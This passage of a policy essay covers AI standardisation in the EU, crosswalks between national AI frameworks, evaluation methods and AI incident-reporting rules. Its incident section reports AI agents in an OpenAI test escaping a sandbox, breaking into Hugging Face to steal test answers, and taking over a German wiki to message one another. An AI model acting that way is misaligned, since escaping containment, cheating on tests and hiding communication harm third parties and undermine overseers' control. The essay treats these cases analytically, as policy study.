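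Those dates may still be tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption. If prEN 18228 comes out on 30 March 2027 as planned and citation takes equally long, the Commission will cite it around the beginning of July, five months before the rules apply to recruitment software. *Making digital regulation work*, a study based on interviews with 23 leading European AI providers, estimates that a company needs six to 12 months to put one technical standard into practice. It lists about 35 planned standards, although no company is likely to need all of them. Companies can start work before the Commission cites a standard, using the published text or even the draft. If the text then changes, redoing some of that work is harder for a firm of ten people than for a large company.

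### Who takes part

To take part in this work, a group that cares about one definition has to pay somebody to read drafts and attend meetings for several years. Even reading a draft can cost money. The Austrian edition of the draft ISO/IEC amendment on generative AI sells for at least €47.55. In Lithuania, anyone could comment on that draft starting on 12 September 2025, but nobody had done so by mid-October.

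About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. The standards bodies of 34 countries have to adopt what the committee produces, and at least 12 of those countries had nobody registered.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies were overrepresented in JTC 21 and that outsiders couldn't see who was writing the rules. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. Earlier that year, the Commission had pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a principle of standards work and part of the code of conduct that participants hear at the start of each meeting. But the same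 code forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers when they use information that isn't in the official minutes. The European Ombudsman noted when opening an inquiry that the Commission had also told the group that only participants receive the minutes and list of participants, for reasons of data protection and copyright.

In its answer to the inquiry, the Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that writing technical requirements takes people who build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also cites a survey of JTC 21 in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working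 group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

These are signs of wider participation, some of which the EU funds. It gives the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions about €4.2 million a year in total, though this covers every kind of standard. The Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process and a lack of specialist skills. The environmental organisation appears to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

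The survey doesn't settle the argument about large companies. A count of experts doesn't show who drafts the text, and an "independent" consultant may have clients in the industry. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that only participants can open. Even there, the list of members shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

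The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting should be open too. The Commission replies that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also says that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that EU countries and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited. The Commission may be right about the law, but once a standard has been cited, it is too late for a member of the public to suggest a better definition.

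The Commission's argument against conflict-of-interest rules is stronger. If experts had to declare that they had no conflict, anyone who works for an AI provider would have to leave JTC 21, which is already short of technical experts. But a public list of the members' employers wouldn't exclude anybody, so this argument doesn't justify keeping that information secret.

CEN and CENELEC replied separately, in a document attached to the Commission's answer. They point to the comment stage, which is open to everyone through the national bodies, and to the formal vote that follows. They have also set up a public website and a LinkedIn group, and they help distribute the trade unions' newsletter, which then had about 500 subscribers. They say this is more than they do for other standards. These efforts make it easier to find out what JTC 21 is working on, but they don't show who proposed a particular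 clause. The comment stage is also a weaker safeguard when comments can be left for the next version and there may be no formal vote.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to meet Commission officials to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). The inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but two days later Anjinho called for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

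The Commission has proposed changes to the general law on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the proposal would strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would add transparency requirements. It would give the public free access to standards developed under EU law, and cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree. More participants usually means more comments, so the Commission may find it difficult to involve more people while cutting the time by a third.

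China is taking a larger part in writing the international standards that Europe often adopts. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, China's market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI whose development China had led. The standard describes a process for managing the quality of data used in analysis and machine learning. The regulator called it an important technical basis for judging compliance with European requirements.

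That description probably overstates its legal importance. Europe adopts many international standards, as it did with the AI vocabulary, but adoption alone doesn't give companies a presumption that they comply with the AI Act. JTC 21 is writing its own standard on datasets for that purpose. Leading a project also doesn't let a country decide the text, because each national body in SC 42 has one vote. Whoever writes the first draft still chooses the definitions that others must argue against.

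China has other ways to spread its terms. It has published translations of 15 of its national AI standards, in languages including English and Lao, and plans to adapt another 78 for international use. A country without its own AI standards could adopt these directly, along with the Chinese definitions, without a vote in SC 42.

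## Matching one country's framework with another's

Countries that won't adopt each other's definitions can still compare them. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches the terms or requirements of one framework with those of another. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The crosswalk shows users how following one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*.

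With a good crosswalk between two frameworks, a company doesn't have to do the same work twice. If the crosswalk is vague, the company may believe it has met a requirement when it has met only part of it.

### How to make a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) gives NIST's instructions for making these tables. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan wrote the instructions for cybersecurity and privacy, but expect the method to work for other subjects.

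The experts making the table first write down who will use it and why. A lawyer checking whether obeying one law satisfies another needs a different table than an engineer looking for advice does. The experts then choose the units to compare. If each of two documents contains ten broad goals and 1,000 detailed instructions, matching the goals takes 100 comparisons and matching the instructions takes a million. Scarfone and colleagues advise against comparing at the most detailed level just because it is possible.

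How closely two frameworks match can depend on whether one compares definitions or whole sections. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* compares the terms in NIST's framework with those in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST's definition of "safe" covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. Japan's definition of safety covers lives, bodies and property, so it looks narrower. But under the Japanese section on safety, companies should also consider the environment and people's minds, so comparing whole sections would show a closer match.

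The experts next decide how the two units in each pair are related. There are five possibilities, shown here with invented requirements:

| Relation of A to B | Requirement A | Requirement B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Test for bias by sex | Check whether results are biased by sex |
| Narrower | Test for bias by sex | Test for bias by sex and age |
| Broader | Test for bias by sex and age | Test for bias by age |
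| Overlapping | Test for bias by sex and age | Test for bias by age and disability |
| Unmatched | Test for bias by sex | Keep logs |

It matters to a company which of two matched requirements is broader, because meeting the broader one also meets the narrower one, but not the reverse. Many existing tables show only that two entries are related, not how, so readers have to study both documents to find out.

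The experts should also record whether they based each decision on wording, meaning or practical effect. For example, two NIST frameworks contain nearly identical sentences about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people. Without the recorded reason, a second expert can't tell whether the first made a mistake. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend having other experts review a sample before anyone fills in the whole table.

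Someone has to update the table when either text changes. In January 2023 NIST published a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risk, using the final draft of that standard. NIST later replaced it with a table that refers to the published standard, dated August 2025 in its public list, *Crosswalk Documents*. Another table with the same date, NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, still cites the draft of the impact assessment standard in a column heading. The draft and the final text may hardly differ, but a careful reader has to compare them to be sure.

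### Why partial matches don't chain

Three invented countries have these rules for employers that use software to sort job applications:

| Requirement | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the software for bias | Yes | No | No |
| Tell applicants that software scores them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Suppose country A's rules overlap with B's, and B's overlap with C's, but A's and C's have nothing in common. An employer that follows only A's rules has done none of the work of complying with C's, even if it has crosswalks from A to B and from B to C.

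Some relations carry over when a table matching A's rules to B's is combined with one matching B's to C's. If A's rule is narrower than B's, and B's is narrower than C's, then A's is narrower than C's. If A's rule includes everything in B's, and B's overlaps with C's, then A's overlaps with C's too. But if A's rule covers only part of B's, the overlap between B's and C's may lie entirely in the other part. So tables that show only that two entries are related can't safely be combined this way.

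Published tables show how matching two frameworks through a third can go wrong. GOVERN 1, the first part of NIST's framework, covers policies and procedures for managing AI risk. The table from NIST (2023) matches it with items under nine headings of AI Verify, including item 12.1. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches item 12.1 with a section of ISO/IEC 42001 on resources, such as data, computing power and staff. If the numbering is the same in both tables, following these matches leads from risk policies to resources.

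A direct NIST table, supplied by Microsoft, instead matches three of the subdivisions of GOVERN 1 with clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 on risk assessment, impact assessment and risk treatment. This can happen even if the tables contain no errors, since item 12.1 may well touch on both policies and resources. But an auditor who followed the chain would start in the wrong section.

### One hub instead of 45 tables

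Comparing each of ten frameworks with every other takes 45 tables, one for each pair. If experts instead match each framework with one common reference, or hub, they need only ten tables. With a hub, they update one table instead of nine when a country revises its framework, and create one new table instead of ten when an eleventh framework is added.

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and recommends crosswalks, tables that match one framework with another, as one way to reduce confusion. The number of possible tables grows quickly with the number of standards. Comparing every pair of 500 standards would take almost 125,000 tables, though most of them would be unnecessary.

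Comparing two frameworks through a hub means chaining two matches, so it fails when the matches are only partial. It works much better if the hub consists of small, separate duties, like the rows in the hiring example. Anyone can then compare country A with country C by reading across two columns, without a separate table for that pair. Agreeing on the rows is the hard part, because one country may want logs kept for six months and another for ten years, and "keep logs" would then have to become at least two rows.

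NIST's AI framework already serves as a partial hub for matching frameworks. NIST lists about a dozen crosswalks between it and other documents, including frameworks from Japan, Singapore and South Korea, several ISO standards and an industry framework. NIST checks that each crosswalk describes the NIST framework accurately, but does not endorse the other document or suggest that either fully covers the other. For cybersecurity, NIST also runs a central catalogue of mappings in a standard, machine-readable format.

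Whoever writes the hub has some influence over what the others can compare. NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, a second comparison with Japan's guidelines, takes its topics from a NIST handbook. In its guidelines, Japan also asks companies to maintain fair competition and promote innovation. NIST doesn't define either topic in its framework, and neither has a row in the table. A Kenyan official using the table to learn about Japan's guidelines might not know that they were missing. An international vocabulary such as ISO/IEC 22989 would be a more neutral hub, but a list of terms doesn't include most of the duties that companies want to compare.

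### What the comparison with Japan found

*Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, covers 39 topics. It records "No differences noted" for 33 of them and differences in emphasis for the other six. On shutting down an AI system, for example, NIST's framework focuses on doing it safely and deciding who is responsible, while Japan's guidelines focus on what to tell affected people afterwards.

According to a footnote, the phrase means only that the comparison identified no major conceptual differences, and some may still exist, so the result doesn't show that the frameworks are 85% compatible. The phrase also appears beside explainability and privacy, although *Crosswalk 1*, published five months earlier, records that Japan's guidelines define neither term. Both results can be correct, because a document can discuss privacy at length without defining it, but a company that must prove it protects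 privacy needs to know what the term covers.

For AI incidents, the table matches three parts of NIST's framework with 26 passages in Japan's guidelines and again lists no differences. The table is a useful index to the material on incidents in both documents, but a company still has to read the 26 passages to learn what it is expected to do.

Two frameworks can match only partly even when both use the word "risk". A later table for AI Verify, NIST (2025), notes that "risk" in NIST's guidance on generative AI includes benefits as well as harms. In the draft European standard on risk management, it refers only to harm. A row that matched "assess risks" in both documents would therefore make the two requirements look more similar than they are.

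### The EU–US list of terms

The EU and the United States instead tried to write shared definitions. In 2021 they set up a Trade and Technology Council, where senior officials discussed subjects such as AI and semiconductors. Its experts collected definitions from each side and chose one, combined them or wrote their own. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2023 with 65 terms.

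Some of the original definitions differed widely. Under the European definition, an AI system was reliable if it behaved as expected, even on inputs it had never seen. The American definition was statistical and concerned how close a first estimate is to later ones. A system could meet one definition and not the other. The experts chose the European definition of reliability and the American definition of safety.

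They left another 41 terms "pending", including "risk", "harm" and "incident", because legislators or other official bodies were still defining them. This sensibly avoided interfering with the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it, but it left the list without some of the words that matter most for a shared approach to risk.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a second edition of its list of AI terms in April 2024, after receiving 34 contributions from outside experts. It added 13 terms and amended 24. It included a definition of an AI system, but still didn't define "risk", "harm" or "incident". Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts saw as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is weak evidence, since people may also stay silent because they haven't noticed a definition or don't expect to use it.

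The AI Act has since settled many of the European definitions, so experts could now return to the pending terms. But the council that would ask them to has stopped meeting. It last met in April 2024, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025) by PISM, a Polish research institute. PISM expected the American government to ignore the council rather than formally abolish it. In May 2025 a French think tank called it "effectively dormant", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank* (2025). The list is still a useful record of what the two sides could agree on in 2024, but a third edition seems unlikely.

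### The Hiroshima process and ASEAN

Japan is working with members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), particularly Singapore, on a newer comparison of ASEAN's framework with the G7's Hiroshima framework for developers of advanced AI. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, the Japanese government adviser Yoichi Iida said they had found some gaps but far more similarities, according to the session transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. He attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences and suggested that other countries could use the same method.

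Iida gave no numbers and didn't describe how closely the entries matched, so it is hard to know how much work the comparison would save a company. The many commonalities are also unsurprising, because the two documents draw on similar principles. Iida explained that the Hiroshima process builds on the OECD's AI principles. ASEAN's guides are voluntary and converge substantially with the OECD's framework, according to a legal study summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026).

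Laws can also differ where voluntary guides agree. ASEAN adopted its guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*. Vietnam has since passed a comprehensive AI law, and Thailand has a draft bill. Even if the regional guide matches the Hiroshima code on nearly every point, a developer might still have to compare the code with Vietnam's law separately.

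A cultural explanation for a gap between two frameworks doesn't remove the gap either. If only one framework calls for chatbot developers to respect local religious customs, both sides may understand why, but a developer still has extra work to do in that market.

### What "transparency" asks for

At the same UN session, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, explained why a shared list of terms doesn't solve his company's problem of following rules in many countries. Infosys built an AI model to match those countries' rules automatically. The model could produce a rough overview, but it failed to match specific requirements.

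Ahmed gave transparency as an example. He said that in ISO's texts the word means that a model must be explainable, while in the AI Act it means that a company must provide evidence such as system logs. A program that matched the two requirements because they use the same word would lead a company to do the wrong task, such as explaining why an applicant got a low score when it needed to provide a log of when the system ran, or vice versa.

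His general point is right, but the example doesn't quite fit the texts. The AI Act deals with logs in Article 12, on record-keeping. Article 13, on transparency, is closer to explainability because it requires providers to make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. It also requires the instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs.

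Ahmed didn't specify which ISO text he meant. ISO/IEC 22989, the main vocabulary, has separate entries for transparency and explainability, so a system can have one without the other. The texts differ in ways that his example leaves out:

| Text | What "transparency" involves |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output, and they receive instructions |
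| AI Act, Article 50 | People learn that they are dealing with AI or looking at certain AI-made content |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | The people concerned can get appropriate information about the system |
| NIST's framework | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its output, whether or not they know they are interacting with it |
| Japan's guidelines | Companies give stakeholders appropriate information within reason, and make sure that others can verify the system where necessary and technically possible |

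In the welfare example, the company could give the city an excellent manual and meet its duty under Article 13 without telling the warehouse worker anything. NIST's definition of transparency includes how much she can find out. The AI Act addresses people in her position elsewhere. Article 86, for instance, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Someone who searched the act only for "transparency" could miss it.

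The EU–US experts had the same difficulty. One of their European sources distinguished between understanding how a system works as a whole, how programmers wrote its code, and how it ran in a particular case. Their agreed entry on opacity describes it as the usual opposite of transparency but drops these distinctions. They also put logging under auditability, not opacity, so logs and transparency would be in different rows there too.

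Ahmed's remedy was to match requirements two or three levels further down and build a shared map of specific controls, meaning the things a company has to do. For transparency, these might include telling people they are dealing with AI, explaining a result, writing instructions and keeping logs. This is the same idea as a hub made of small duties. Software could help draft such a map, but someone who understands the law would have to check it, because most of the difficult cases involve requirements that use the same words but impose different duties.

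### Why agreed words still need agreed tests

Two countries can agree on a definition and still get different results when they apply it. Suppose both define a safe chatbot as one that refuses at least 90% of harmful requests, and both send it the same 1,000 requests. It refuses 820 outright, fully helps with 50, and responds to the other 130 with a warning followed by some of the information. The chatbot passes with 95% in a country that counts those 130 responses as refusals, and fails with 82% in one that doesn't.

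The number of attempts also affects test results. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of complying each time it receives a particular harmful request, a tester who asks once will usually see a refusal, while one who asks ten times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming the attempts are independent. Both testers could accurately report how the chatbot behaved, but a crosswalk of their definitions wouldn't explain why their reports differ.

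Language is another source of disagreement. Costa Rica's co-chair of the UN session pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. Translating an English test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a literal translation may turn a dangerous request into one that no real user would make. Testers also need people who can judge the answers in each language.

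Members of the network of government institutes that test advanced AI have run joint tests in several languages, which can help them see where their methods differ. To run such tests, the institutes have to agree on details that no definition covers, such as how many times to ask a model each question and what counts as a refusal.

Costa Rica proposed working on evaluation methods in several languages before the 2027 dialogue, and eventually having countries recognise one another's tests. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, also sees evaluation as an area where countries can find common ground despite their different approaches to regulation (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Agreement on evaluation seems realistic because a country can recognise another's tests without having to accept its limits.

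## A common form for reporting AI incidents

Countries that regulate and test AI differently could still record its failures in the same way. The OECD has designed a 29-field form for this purpose, which anyone can fill in, from government officials to people harmed by AI systems. However, companies' obligations to report incidents come from laws in places such as the EU, China and California, and these laws cover very different events.

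### From definitions to a form

The OECD started with definitions, which experts and governments discussed for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the resulting definitions. Each term covers an event, circumstance or series of events involving the development, use or malfunction of AI systems.

| OECD term | What distinguishes it |
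|---|---|
| AI incident | It "directly or indirectly leads to" injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | It leads to a death, serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of those rights or laws, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
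| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | It "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident |

The Dutch benefits scandal, after which many children went into foster care, was clearly a serious incident but probably not a disaster, because the country could cope with it. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property. Each country may decide what "serious" means, so two regulators could apply the definitions correctly and still assign the same event different levels of severity.

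*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the definitions into a form. It takes 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. It keeps the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources and adds 19 to fill gaps, such as who is submitting the report.

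| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| The incident | Title; description; how the AI is related to it; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | | Who was affected; effects on human rights; OECD AI principles concerned |
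| Economic context | | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data | | Link to the training data |
| Model | | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task | | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other | | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

Many fields have preset answers, so an office in Lisbon can count reports from Seoul without translating them. Some answers are too broad for this to work well. For example, "overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single answer to how the AI is related to the incident, so a count would combine cases where investigators trusted a score too much with cases where criminals cloned a voice. The office would have to read the accompanying text to tell them apart.

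A report can be complete without a date, a country or the name of the system. This helps people like the warehouse worker, who may not know which program stopped her benefit, but it makes it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory, and a regulator that receives reports from companies should probably require those three first.

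There is little evidence that anyone uses the form yet. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it and planned to open the OECD's monitor to public submissions, but the monitor's published method still relies on news articles. The European Commission wants its reporting to align with the form, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Even so, the Commission has written its own templates, one for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

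### What the laws require

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | High-risk rules start in December 2027 |
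| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | In force; the governor has asked for proposals to widen it |
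| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | Government | In force |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, as when a person acts on a system's bad recommendation. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains that the provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

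It is unclear whom Article 73 currently binds. The law that postponed the high-risk rules changed the dates for sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them the duty to report has little to apply to.

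The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives August 2026 as the expected start date for the final version. Under the draft, banks and other financial firms would file an extra report under the Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights, because they already report major computer failures under another law.

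In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes an incident involves one system and one event. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone agreeing to raise them. No single company could report that as a failure of its product. The OECD's approach suits such cases better because its definition covers a series of events and several AI systems, and its form has a box for interactions between systems.

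Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accept firmer deadlines than "without undue delay". These include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code also treats near misses, which the act does not mention, as a reason to reassess a model's risks (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

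California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A welfare-screening program would normally be trained with far fewer. Penalties can reach $1 million, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

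In China, companies must report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. A company may therefore have to report a chatbot's answer that hurt nobody, but would not have to report an AI error that stopped someone's benefits, because that error involves no illegal content.

### One incident on the form

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to the test.

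If OpenAI had used the OECD's form, its main answers might have looked like this. The first seven are mandatory.

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agents leave a test environment and break into Hugging Face |
| Description | As above |
| How the AI is related | Direct cause |
| Submitter | OpenAI, the developer |
| Supporting material | Public statements by Hugging Face (16 July) and OpenAI (21 July) |
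| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic or property |
| Date | July 2026 |
| System | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| Who was affected | Business |
| Several AI systems interacting | Yes |
| Autonomy | High, with no person in the loop |
| Amount of harm | Not public |

The severity is debatable. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. That seems enough to classify the event as an incident, but the public facts don't establish the serious harm to property needed to classify it as a serious incident. If the datasets included personal information, the submitter should also tick the box for fundamental rights.

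The completed form would help people count such events but not prevent the next one. Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard it was for the models to escape, what instructions they had, how OpenAI noticed, and how long that took. The OECD's form has no separate fields for these questions. Perset and colleagues expected that authorities might need further guidelines to get such details from companies with privileged access.

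It is also doubtful that American law required any report. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in order to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

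Arnold and Llerena think the breach may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all. The models may have used every available means to complete the task without hiding anything. Their main criticism of the definition, which is convincing, is that investigators often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until they have the kind of information a report is supposed to provide. And even a compulsory report needs little more than the date and a short summary.

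The EU's reporting requirements are disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. But Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, as TNW notes, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was never released. The act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how the act applies when a model escapes from a closed test into the real world, according to MLex (2026).

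Two other cases show how differently the rules treat different kinds of harm. In the first, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months in spring 2026, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown any measurable harm. The second is the warehouse worker's case, assuming that her city is in the EU and that stopping her benefit broke a law protecting fundamental rights.

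| | Hugging Face breach | Wiki takeover | Warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD term | AI incident | Probably an AI hazard | AI incident |
| Article 73 | No report | No report | Report, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Article 55 | Disputed | Doubtful, but OpenAI filed a report | No report |
| California | Probably no report | Probably no report | No report |
| China | No report | No report | No report |

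If a country counted only the reports its own law requires, its picture of AI incidents would be very different from its neighbour's, even if both used the same form.

California may widen its definition. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to propose by 16 November how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI has also called for the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for model conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, and the Hugging Face breach fits that description.

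### What other industries have learned

Legislators who want to write better reporting rules can look at industries that have had such rules for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

A reporting system usually either helps an industry learn from its mistakes or holds companies responsible for harm. Few do both well, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report what went wrong.

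Mandatory reporting suits severe harm. Airlines must report certain accidents, and hospitals must report the worst injuries. Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. But such laws need precise wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had taken both the data and the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%.

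Near misses are far more common than serious harm, so they offer more to learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused no harm. Reporting near misses is usually voluntary, and researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own. The threshold for accepting reports still needs to be set carefully, because a system that accepts every complaint about a chatbot could make the useful reports hard to find.

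Wei and Heim describe aviation's voluntary reporting system as the gold standard. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, the space agency, which removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. It matters that NASA doesn't regulate airlines. By contrast, the EU's AI Office both receives reports about general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them, which suits accountability better than learning. California gives the two jobs to different offices, but that will encourage candour only if companies trust the office that receives reports not to help the other build a case against them.

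A reporting system copied from aviation may not work for AI. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers might behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and already keep many technical details secret. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

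Confidentiality may encourage people to report incidents. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to do so if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But investigators can't ask follow-up questions if nobody knows who sent a report. A sensible compromise is for the receiving office to know the reporter's identity and remove it before sharing the report.

It is hard to choose a single recipient for AI incident reports because the information is scattered among developers, the companies that use their models, and the people affected. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The US Coast Guard runs one reporting centre that forwards reports of pollution and rail accidents, among other things, to the right agencies. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies together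 have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A common form would help most when a company has to report to several agencies, because it could write one report and send it to all of them.

Wei and Heim drew these lessons only from US industries with well-established reporting systems. They didn't calculate whether the benefits of reporting AI incidents would exceed the costs. The evidence is therefore stronger on how to design a reporting system than on whether one is the best use of a regulator's money.

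### Incidents that companies don't report

A form only records the incidents that someone submits, and companies have obvious reasons not to report their own. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

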